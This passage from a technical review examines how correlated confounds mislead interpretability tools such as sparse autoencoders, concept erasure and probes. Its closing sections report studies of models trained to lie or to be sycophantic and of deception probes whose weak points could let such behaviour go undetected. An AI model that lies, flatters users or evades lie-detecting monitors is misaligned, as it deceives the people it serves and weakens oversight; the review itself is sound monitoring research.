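| ReLU | Pythia-70M | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ReLU | Gemma-2-2B | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | Pythia-70M | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Top-K | Gemma-2-2B | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | Pythia-70M | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | Gemma-2-2B | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to more than three times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other concept values, so each averages about 40% of the intended effect. Some individual latents were much more precise, and the best had a selectivity above 1.

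Mueller and colleagues measured selectivity at only these two correlations and found no consistent trend. Selectivity clearly fell in one of six comparisons and clearly rose in two, so planted correlation cannot be the main cause of the side effects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 explains many disappointing steering results, because a merged latent pushes the model towards several features at once. This is unlikely to apply to the ReLU autoencoders here, because they had so many active latents.

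When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents together, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects at both correlations, so interactions between latents do not explain the side effects either. Choosing latents by their estimated influence on the output, instead of their correlation with a label, produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity.

They also published a few texts from autoencoders trained at correlations of 0 and 1, in which the planted correlation does seem to matter. Steering Gemma-2-2B towards science at the start of a fairy tale produced a girl with a congenital heart condition in both cases, but with the autoencoder trained at a correlation of 1, she was also brave. Steering Pythia-70M towards positive sentiment produced a vague remark about an important part of a process with the autoencoder trained at 0, and a remark about a material in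 an air-conditioning system with the one trained at 1. So few examples cannot establish a trend, but they illustrate an error that an auditor might meet, in which a latent labelled "positive sentiment" could partly represent science.

### A synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features

A language model represents far more than four concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger test, using artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. With so many features in so few dimensions, their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Many of the features also form a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent, "dog", is active too. The recommended autoencoder is deliberately too narrow, with 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features. Autoencoders for language models are probably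 too narrow as well.

The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and scores it by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that are correct) with recall (the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches). The best type of autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic-regression probes trained on the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the information needed for better detection was present.

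The team then varied the strength of the random correlations between features. As it rose, most autoencoders explained more of the variance in the activations, while F1 fell slightly. Better reconstruction with worse detection is what one would expect if the autoencoders merged correlated features. The one autoencoder whose reconstruction did not improve had many latents that had stopped responding. A second recovery score, based on the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and that of its matching feature, showed no clear trend.

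Superposition had a larger effect. The researchers increased it by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which forces the features to overlap more. Most autoencoders explained less of the variance as a result. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose their latents one at a time, explained more of it, but their F1 and recovery scores fell. They apparently used accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction without learning the features.

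These results do not show that strong correlation is harmless, because the typical correlations tested were probably weak. The setting varied from 0 to 0.25 is a scale factor s in the data generator, not a correlation coefficient. The generator gives each feature 25 random numbers of typical size s and computes the correlation between two features from the products of their numbers, so a typical correlation is about 5s², or 0.05 at the benchmark's standard setting of s = 0.1. The generator also shrinks all the numbers if any feature's numbers become too large. With 16,384 features, this should happen once s passes about 0.13. Typical correlations then stay at about 0.08 even if s increases further, and converting them into on-off patterns of activity weakens them more.

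The sweep therefore covers only the lowest part of the range that Mueller and colleagues tested. The hierarchy was present at every setting. It creates much stronger dependence, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that superposition and the hierarchy hid the effect of the added correlations.

### Failures with independent features

Autoencoders can miss most features even when the features are uncorrelated. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so its width and sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a high cosine similarity with it.

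When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, while the Top-K autoencoder recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, Top-K recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200. The task was therefore solvable, and the other autoencoders failed because of how they searched for a solution. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit for each input allows fewer wrong solutions than a limit that applies only on average.

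A correlation sweep that starts from such low recovery could easily produce a misleadingly flat curve. If an autoencoder finds 8% of the features at zero correlation, recovery can't fall much further, and the features it does find are the common ones that are easiest to learn.

The usual tests on language models may not reveal the problem. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B whose latent directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders:

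| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as rated by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The constraint still leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature. With the directions frozen completely, variance explained fell to 0.58, and the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 at the higher L0 settings. But in one comparison, single-latent detection accuracy was 0.70 with both frozen and learned directions. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Detection scores of this kind could therefore stay level in a correlation sweep even if the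 autoencoder had learned nothing about the concept.

### Comparing recovery scores between datasets

Recovery scores also depend on properties of the data unrelated to which features occur together. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the scaling that a model's last linear step applies to its activations. If this step multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, the same error counts 10,000 times as much in the first direction, so an autoencoder trained on the scaled values mainly fits that direction.

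In synthetic data with known features, Xiao and Wilson increased the ratio between the largest and the smallest scaling factor from 1 to 100. Average recovery, measured by cosine similarity, fell gradually from 0.91 to 0.51. Undoing the scaling before training brought recovery back to 0.91, although both versions of the data contain the same information. But when the features had their simple form after the scaling instead of before it, undoing the scaling lowered recovery from 0.84 to 0.48.

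Xiao and Wilson also varied the similarity of the feature directions, the number of features active at once, and the learning rate. With a scaling ratio of 100, removing the scaling improved recovery in 10 of 12 combinations of these settings, so the better choice of training data depended on the settings. The two advise against comparing absolute recovery scores even between their own experiments, because the experiments used different numbers of samples and amounts of training.

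Similar feature directions can also inflate any recovery score based on cosine similarity. Suppose an autoencoder uses two latents for one feature and none for another. If the two features are perpendicular, the matched latents score 1 and 0, for an average of 0.5. If the features have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the same failure scores 1 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8. Concepts that often occur together may well have similar directions in a language model, as Klein found for opinions of food and service in restaurant reviews. A recovery score could therefore stay level or rise as the correlation in the dataset increases, even while the autoencoder separates the features less well.

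## Removing a concept to test whether the model uses it

Concept removal takes a concept out of a model's activations. If the model then does worse at its task, it presumably used the concept. Elazar and others introduced this test in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). It goes further than probing, which measures only whether a concept can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the test assumes the concept can be removed effectively without disturbing other information.

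Correlation can make this assumption false. Suppose a model sorts biographies by profession, and an auditor removes gender to test whether the model uses it. Gender is the target, and profession is the confound. If the procedure also removes part of the profession feature, accuracy falls, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the model used gender.

### Iterative null-space projection

The original test removes concepts with iterative null-space projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel and others published in 2020. It repeats three steps:

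- Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations, and scale its weight vector w to length 1.
- Replace every activation vector h with h − (w · h)w, which deletes everything along w.
- Train a new probe on the result. If it still predicts the concept better than always guessing the more common value, delete its direction too.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) points out that each round removes one dimension of variation from the activations but keeps the number of entries in each vector the same. The auditor then runs the rest of the model, unchanged, on the modified activations.

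### How projection makes a fair classifier unfair

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with activations that have only two coordinates, a gender reading g and a profession reading m. A fair classifier uses only the sign of m. If the gender probe's direction tilts towards profession by an angle θ, the projection changes the profession reading to

m′ = cos²θ · (m − g·tan θ).

With no tilt, the projection leaves m unchanged. The classifier originally assigns the same profession to two people with m = 0.4 and gender readings of +1 and −1. After a projection with θ = 30°, their profession readings are about −0.13 and 0.73, so it assigns them different professions. The classifier's weights have not changed, but its input now contains gender.

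The tangent of the tilt θ is the probe's confound weight divided by its target weight, and the classifier takes on this ratio with the opposite sign. For a least-squares probe at ρ = 0.8, θ is about 30° if both readings have a noise variance of 1, but only about 1° if the variance is 0.01.

Even with a perfect probe, repeated projection can remove more than gender. After the first projection removes gender, the next probe can still predict it from correlated information about profession, which the next projection then removes.

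Kumar and colleagues prove more generally, under the premises of their lemma on probes, that the first projection either mixes the two features or, if the probe gives the concept no weight, damages only the task's feature. Later projections cannot repair this. Each one shrinks the activations further as long as the new probe finds a new direction in which they are not already zero, so enough rounds can destroy all the information.

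### Removal from classifiers that never used the concept

To test this, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to frozen clean classifiers. This should not have changed the classifiers' accuracy. Besides the number-word task and MultiNLI, they used two sets of tweets. In one, the task was to detect whether a tweet mentions another user, and the concept was the author's gender. In the other, the task was sentiment, and the concept was the author's race, inferred from dialect.

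On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every agreement rate, and it fell sooner when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, it also ended at chance for every κ above 0.5, and on the tweets it ended below 60%. These three classifiers avoided this damage only when the data was uncorrelated. An auditor using amnesic probing would have concluded that all the damaged classifiers relied on the concept.

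If the auditor stops after only a few projections, the damage increases gradually with κ. After about 20 projections, the result instead changes abruptly between κ = 0.5 and the next higher setting.

Stopping early can also change which features the classifier uses. At κ = 0.8 on the synthetic text, accuracy first dropped after six or seven projections. By then, changing a text's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had ignored length. The projections had mixed length into the number-word feature, as in the gender example.

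Retraining the final classifier after each projection reduced the damage, but for κ above 0.8, accuracy still fell by more than 20% on the three datasets tested this way. On the synthetic text at κ = 0.8, the classifier's sensitivity to length was about 10 percentage points when its accuracy first dropped.

### Adversarial removal

Adversarial removal is meant to prevent a network from representing the concept. It trains the network together with a probe for the concept, adjusting the network's internal layers to improve task performance while making the probe fail.

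The probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the concept has been removed. A probe can reach an accuracy of κ using the profession feature alone, and it can reach the same accuracy on a network that keeps some of the gender feature. Kumar and colleagues prove that training can even favor such a network, because the gender feature widens the margin on the main task.

They measured the remaining reliance with a spuriousness score,

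|1 − A/A*|,

where A is the classifier's accuracy on counterexamples and A* is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score at every κ but left it well above zero. On both sets of tweets, it brought no significant reduction. None of the adversarial strengths they tried, from 0.00001 to 2, removed the reliance completely.

The method also created reliance on the concept where there had been none. On synthetic text with 10% of the labels flipped, ordinary training gave a spuriousness score of zero at every κ, while adversarial training gave a positive score that rose with κ. With no flipped labels, both scores were zero. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the problem.

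### Why complete linear erasure changes the task's feature

Later methods replace the repeated probes with a direct calculation. Belrose and others proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear classifier can recover a concept if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Their LEACE method meets this condition with the smallest possible change to the activations. Mean projection, an earlier method, removes the difference between the two averages with a single projection. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found both methods more targeted than INLP, which makes random changes to the activations.

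The condition itself causes trouble when the concept correlates with the task. If surgeons are more often men, the average profession reading differs between men and women, and equalising the averages means changing that reading. In the example with two readings, the only information that can survive is

m − ρg.

A fair classifier that still uses the profession coordinate therefore gains a gender weight of −ρ relative to profession. This error grows linearly with ρ, from zero at ρ = 0, no matter how little noise the readings contain. It is an overcorrection, because people whose gender is typical of their profession become the hardest to classify.

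Toy data from Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, fit this calculation. Their activations had one feature for the task, one for the concept and 18 irrelevant ones. They removed the concept using correlated data, refitted a linear classifier and tested it on uncorrelated data, where m − ρg has a correlation of 1/√(1 + ρ²) with m. Given the 83.7% accuracy they measured at ρ = 0, this implies 80.0% at ρ = 0.4 and 73.8% at ρ = 0.8, the same accuracies they measured for LEACE.

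An auditor testing on data with the same correlation would see a larger fall. By the same calculation, a classifier that never used the concept would drop to about 67.5% at ρ = 0.8.

INLP failed at much weaker correlations on the toy data. Its accuracy was 83.4% at ρ = 0.1, 73.9% at 0.3, 61.6% at 0.5 and 55.7% at 0.9, so most of the drop occurred at low ρ. More training data made the failure worse, because the probes could then detect weaker relations between the concept and the task's feature. The correlation at which INLP fails therefore depends on dataset size.

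### Joint subspace estimation

Holstege, Wouters and others proposed joint subspace estimation (JSE) to avoid removing the task's feature. JSE fits one linear classifier for the concept and one for the task at the same time, and requires their directions to be perpendicular. It then removes a direction only if that direction predicts the concept better than guessing and better than it predicts the task.

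The table shows average accuracy on uncorrelated test data. Waterbirds and CelebA have their usual targets and confounds. In this version of MultiNLI, the task is to detect contradictions, and the concept is a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence. The researchers trained each network on correlated data, removed the concept from its final activations and refitted the last layer.

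| Data | Removal method | κ = 0.5 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.8 | κ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 89.7% | 89.3% | 89.2% | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | INLP | 90.0% | 89.9% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 82.0% |
| Waterbirds | LEACE | 89.6% | 89.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | JSE | 89.7% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | None | 86.0% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
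| CelebA | INLP | 85.8% | 85.7% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 73.0% |
| CelebA | LEACE | 86.1% | 85.7% | 82.3% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| CelebA | JSE | 85.9% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 85.5% | 84.9% |
| MultiNLI | None | 84.6% | 84.4% | 83.7% | 80.5% | 74.3% |
| MultiNLI | INLP | 84.6% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 66.6% | 55.0% |
| MultiNLI | LEACE | 84.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| MultiNLI | JSE | 84.6% | 84.4% | 83.8% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

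LEACE degrades gradually on all three datasets. On the two image sets at κ = 0.9, it lowers accuracy more than the confound did. It also overcorrects on Waterbirds at κ = 0.9, where accuracy after LEACE was 61% and 79% for the two matching combinations of bird and background, but 91% and 95% for the two mismatched ones. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a network that relies on the background does better on the matching images.

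INLP degrades gradually on the images but suddenly on MultiNLI, where it loses 17 points between κ = 0.7 and 0.8. Up to κ = 0.7, its accuracy on every combination of task and concept stays within about 1.5 points of the untreated network's. It may therefore have removed very little, so the flat curve over this range doesn't show that removal succeeded. At κ = 0.8, results also varied far more between the five runs than at lower settings, probably because only some runs had collapsed.

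JSE stayed level on Waterbirds and lost about a point on CelebA, but on MultiNLI it did no better than LEACE. The researchers suspect that training made the two concepts overlap in the text model's activations. Adversarial removal, which they tested on the image datasets, helped little. At κ = 0.9 on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% for the untreated network and 88% for JSE.

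These networks were trained on correlated data, so the results show how well removal repairs a model. In a separate experiment that is closer to amnesic probing, the researchers trained a text classifier on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks and varied κ only in the data used for removal. JSE caused no loss of accuracy, while the other methods removed more of the task's feature as κ rose.

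JSE gives up the guarantee that no linear classifier can recover the concept, and it needs labels for the task. It also requires the concept and task directions to be roughly perpendicular. When they were 75° apart in the toy data, JSE became slightly less accurate but still beat the other methods. Klein's directions for opinions of food and service were only about 34 to 49° apart, much closer than in this test.

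*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) proposes checking a removal for completeness, which is how thoroughly it erases the concept, and selectivity, which is how little it changes other properties. Separate validation probes measure both. Like any probes, they would need training data in which the concept and the other properties are uncorrelated.

### Erasure that preserves task information

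Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, kept LEACE's guarantee and added a second condition. If Σ_xz is the covariance of the activations with the concept and Σ_xy their covariance with the task label, their method, SPLICE, finds a transformation P that satisfies

PΣ_xz = 0 and PΣ_xy = Σ_xy.

Among all such transformations, it chooses the one that changes the activations least.

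They also proved that this makes no difference if one refits the last layer without a penalty on large weights. SPLICE, LEACE and mean projection then produce identical predictions, because all three delete the same directions and differ only in how they arrange what is left. The arrangement matters when the last layer stays frozen, as in amnesic probing, or is refit with a penalty.

Two experiments tested the case with a penalty. One removed gender from a classifier that recognises professors from their biographies, and the other removed language from a classifier that detects toxicity in online comments. As the correlation between task and concept rose, SPLICE's advantage over LEACE grew in both average and worst-group accuracy on uncorrelated test data.

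With only two readings, SPLICE cannot keep more information than LEACE. It turns the profession reading into

(m − ρg) / (1 − ρ²),

which contains just as much gender relative to profession. The division restores the covariance with the task by amplifying what is left, more than fivefold at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1, no solution exists. SPLICE can therefore help only if the activations contain other directions that carry task information.

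Its results on frozen language models show both the benefit and the distortion. The researchers measured how much a profession's stereotype ("plumber") and its factual gender ("waitress") changed the odds that Llama 2 7B would continue a sentence with "he" instead of "she". Before removal, a one-unit increase in the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6, and a one-unit increase in the factual score by 15.7. Perfect removal of the stereotype would change the first factor to 1 and leave the second unchanged. LEACE changed them to 0.85 and 12.1, and SPLICE to 0.79 and 24.3.

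Both methods thus slightly reversed the stereotype, and SPLICE made the model rely more on factual gender. In Llama 3 8B, however, the factual factor fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLICE and to 7.7 with LEACE. The researchers acknowledge that SPLICE can distort activations and sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

### Activation patching and circuit discovery

Activation patching copies activations between two runs of the model instead of erasing a concept. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes running the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted version, then repeating the corrupted run with some activations taken from the clean one. If this restores the original output, the copied activations carried the information the model needed to produce it. Interchange interventions follow the same principle, and circuit discovery uses such tests to find the components that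 produce a behaviour.

A limited search found no study that tests any of these methods while varying the strength of a planted correlation.

The design of patching experiments suggests a different weakness from that of erasure. Basic patching trains no probe, so a correlated dataset cannot tilt a probe's direction. Copying a component that the model ignores also leaves the output unchanged, which protects a clean model from this kind of false alarm. The risk is in the choice of prompts. If the corrupted prompt changes the confound along with the target, the researcher may conclude that a component carries the target when it carries the confound.

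Suppose a researcher samples from balanced data in which the target and the confound agree at rate κ, and randomly pairs prompts that differ in the target. The confound changes in the matching direction in κ² of the pairs and in the opposite direction in (1 − κ)² of them, or 81% and 1% at κ = 0.9. The average change in the confound is proportional to 2κ − 1, or ρ, so the resulting error should grow gradually if the output responds linearly. Pairs that differ only in the target would avoid this error. Methods that learn which direction to patch, such as Distributed Alignment Search, may also have the same problems as probes.

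Patching can also introduce error by counting a component's interactions with other components as part of its measured effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that in a well-known GPT-2 circuit, these interactions hid some components and exaggerated the importance of others. The interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, so they could be larger when prompts differ in both the target and the confound.

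## Complete correlation, and how close real audit data come to it

When the correlation ρ between target and confound reaches 1, every training example has both properties or neither. Labelling the examples by the target or by the confound then gives the same dataset, so no amount of such data can show which property the labels refer to. A classifier can fit the data perfectly using the target, the confound, or any mixture of the two. Which it uses depends on the learning method's inductive biases, such as the max-margin bias toward high-variance features.

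Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrated this with probes for truth. In a game, a language model's prompt contained a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asked for it. The model was supposed to give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the true bit on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe could equally have learned to detect the required answer. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for one is exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the other.

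One Gemma-2-9B model, trained by reinforcement learning to play the game, lied to rivals every time. The probe's AUROC for the true bit in conversations with rivals was 0.006, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so an auditor shouldn't conclude from the low AUROC that the model had stopped representing the truth. The probes trained on both also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from breaking the correlation. And because the prompt contained the bit, the probes may have detected a copy of the input.

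The probes trained only on allies did not always learn the same property. In earlier layers of the same model, they ranked the true bit perfectly. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, they scored 0.815 and 0.969. For one Llama-3.1-8B prompt, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt with a probe trained on a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival conversations were 0.080 and 0.986.

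The ambiguity can also affect what a model does. To create sycophantic models, Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned language models on conversations in which a model confirms a user's answer to an arithmetic problem. The user was always right, so the data fitted "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user proposes" equally well. Africa and Mani discarded runs in which fine-tuning failed to produce the intended misbehaviour. In the remaining runs, the models also confirmed wrong answers. They then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, and these increased the sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Such methods use few or no outside labels, so they give the model little evidence about which rule its trainers meant.

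### A strength for each feature

A 2026 experiment measured which of two perfectly correlated features a classifier learns. The researchers chose 37 two-valued features of text, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and emotional or neutral tone. They could build all four combinations for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. For each of these pairs, they trained classifiers on two combinations, such as Spanish code against English prose, and tested them on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. They then repeated this with the correlation reversed, for a total of 1,326 tests.

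Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the labels. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-1.7B to classify the passages. Separately, they trained linear probes on its activations, averaged over each passage. They scored each contest by the log-odds with which the classifier followed feature A instead of feature B, averaged over the two unseen combinations. Then they gave every feature a single strength s, chosen so that

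score for A over B ≈ s_A − s_B.

These strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. The researchers predicted each pair's winner from strengths fitted to the other pairs, and were right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuning.

The strongest features included language and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters throughout a passage. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One test set lying against emotional tone, using a passage in which every sentence was false but the tone was flat. The classifier labeled the passage according to its tone, with odds of about 270 to 1. Making the lies more blatant had some effect on fine-tuned classifiers but almost none on probes.

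Simple geometry explains most of the probe results. Let a be the shift in the average activations when feature A changes, and b the shift when feature B changes. On perfectly correlated data, a difference-of-means probe has weights proportional to a + b. Its score for a passage with A but without B is then proportional to

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖².

The overlap between the two directions cancels, so the probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further. The researchers' logistic probes behaved roughly this way, and the ranking of features was almost the same in four other language models.

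Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually shifted fine-tuned classifiers towards it, and in a 27-billion-parameter model this worked even when that feature was lying. It did not help the probes, because it barely changed the activations on the passage itself. Fine-tuned classifiers also responded to short planted marks, such as a random string, much more than one would expect from the activations.

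Assigning each feature a single strength does not explain every result. One fine-tuned model learned mood when confident writing was happy and hedged writing was sad, but learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. When two features were similarly strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label. Retraining on identical data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

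The researchers rate their work as slightly less rigorous than a mid-project update from a research training programme. A person designed the experiments and wrote the report, but an automated AI system ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The writer thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but is about 80% confident in the overall account. The main worry is the generated passages, which the researchers only spot-checked. "Lying" here also means a false claim in a passage written on request, so the ranking may not apply to a probe for lies that a model tells on its own.

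### How many counterexamples remain

When correlation is nearly complete, similar values of the agreement rate κ can correspond to very different numbers of counterexamples in a classifier's data. The table gives the expected number in 1,000 examples and the chance that a random sample contains none.

| κ | ρ | Counterexamples in 1,000 | Chance of none in 1,000 | Chance of none in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
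| 0.9 | 0.8 | 100 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 10 | below 0.01% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 1 | 37% | 82% |

A small sample can therefore be completely correlated even if its population is not. An auditor who finds no counterexamples among 1,000 examples can conclude with 95% confidence only that κ is above about 0.997.

In the feature-strength experiment, the researchers also added counterexamples labelled by the weaker feature. For both probes and fine-tuning, the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the data. This differs from least squares with unlimited data, where reliance depends only on the share. This may be because a max-margin classifier depends only on its margin points, so adding matching examples that it already classifies correctly, beyond the margin, doesn't change it.

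The result also depends on which counterexamples are present. In another test, the researchers added one of the two missing combinations and labelled it by the weaker feature. For example, a classifier meant to detect code would be trained on Spanish code, English code and English prose, but not Spanish prose. Classifiers trained this way handled the missing combination correctly in only 69% of cases. Most failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying, and failure was systematic when the other feature was much stronger. If the three combinations are equally common, ρ is only 0.5. The X-ray experiment also lacks one combination, healthy patients with a hospital tag.

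### Natural correlations and benchmark settings

Few ordinary datasets are completely correlated. Klein reports how often the confounds in the probe experiments occur with their targets before resampling. In BiasBios, 85% of surgeons are male and 91% of nurses are female. In CEBaB, opinions of the food and service match in 80% of reviews in one service class and 73% in the other. In the Amazon reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative texts and 30% of positive texts, while first-person wording appears in 66% and 68%, respectively. The table converts these rates to κ and ρ, assuming classes of equal size, and includes the values already given for Waterbirds and CelebA.

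| Dataset | Target | Confound | κ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird | Background | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| BiasBios | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| CEBaB | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.49 | −0.02 |

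Waterbirds has the highest value, but its creators chose that value when they pasted birds onto backgrounds. The natural datasets range from no correlation to about 0.76, so errors that begin only near complete correlation would rarely arise in data like these. Klein's setting of κ = 0.9 is close to the natural rate for the biographies, while the rate for the restaurant reviews falls between the settings of 0.7 and 0.9.

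The correlation alone does not determine how much harm a confound does. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measured the harm by training two models on each benchmark. One received ordinary training, and the other gave more weight to examples from rare groups, which discourages use of the confound. They then compared the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst test group:

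K = log(probability under the reweighted model / probability under the ordinary model).

A high K means the confound makes the task much harder for the ordinary model. When Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, K rose in both. As the least-squares model would predict, adding noise to the birds also raised K, and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it.

They also built a dataset of animals and plants photographed in Asia or Europe, with exactly the same group sizes as Waterbirds. The correlation is the same, but K was only 0.22, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds, because the continent is hard to recognise in a photograph. CelebA's ρ is only 0.31, but its K was the highest, at 2.39, because K describes the worst group and few of CelebA's blond people are men. CheXpert, with race and gender as confounds, had a K of 1.35.

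K depends on the network as well as the data, so values for image and text benchmarks are not comparable. Computing K also requires labels for the confound, and Bell and colleagues found that K detected the correlation less well when those labels contained errors.

### Training data for lie detectors

Researchers who build probes to monitor language models often have to elicit the bad behaviour themselves. For example, they may instruct a model to lie and compare its answers with honest ones. The label then matches the presence of the instruction in every example. If lying is as weak a feature in such data as it is in the generated passages, a probe will tend to learn to detect the instruction instead.

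Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the original test, false answers came from a model with a character prompt and true answers from a model with an ordinary assistant prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. To separate the prompt from the label, they placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt. They also built a compliance test in which the correct answer violated a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The table shows the AUROC of five of the earlier probes and one new probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

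| What differed between honest and dishonest training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest or dishonest, before the same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Instruction and answer, followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Only the answer, after the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
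| Only the truth of a simple statement | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe: truth of a statement, including answers to prompts that demand falsehoods | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The two earlier probes whose training prompts did not reveal the label barely changed when the test prompts became identical. Two others fell below chance, but the prompt may not account for the whole drop, because a true answer after a character prompt is also unlikely and goes against the instruction to play the character. An older probe, trained on nearly the same instructions and facts as the probe in the first row but fitted with a different method, fell only from 0.921 to 0.824. When the correlation in the training data is complete, the fitting method can affect how far a probe's score falls.

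Removing one confound did not remove the others. The probe trained on answers to the same prompt scored 0.901 with the character prompt but 0.032 on the compliance test. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe partly on examples in which obeying the prompt meant giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. Its score on the characters is better evidence, because they did not train it on role-play. Unknown confounds probably remain, because on Gemma 4 31B one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their confound tests but 0.171 with the same character prompt.

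The wording of the instructions can matter more than anything else in the training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on factual statements that followed either an honest or a deceptive system prompt. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. A probe trained with standard prompts scored 0.984 on a test in which the model was instructed to lie. It scored 0.374 on a test that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned, and 0.518 on a test of deliberate underperformance.

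Natarajan and colleagues interpret the probes as detecting an intention to deceive, and they recommend matching the training prompts to the kind of deception that an organisation fears. For the pressured lies, the best matching prompts raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. They chose these prompts using the test results, so an auditor would probably see a smaller gain. The probes could also be responding mainly to an instruction to deceive, since that instruction was the only difference between the two classes in training.

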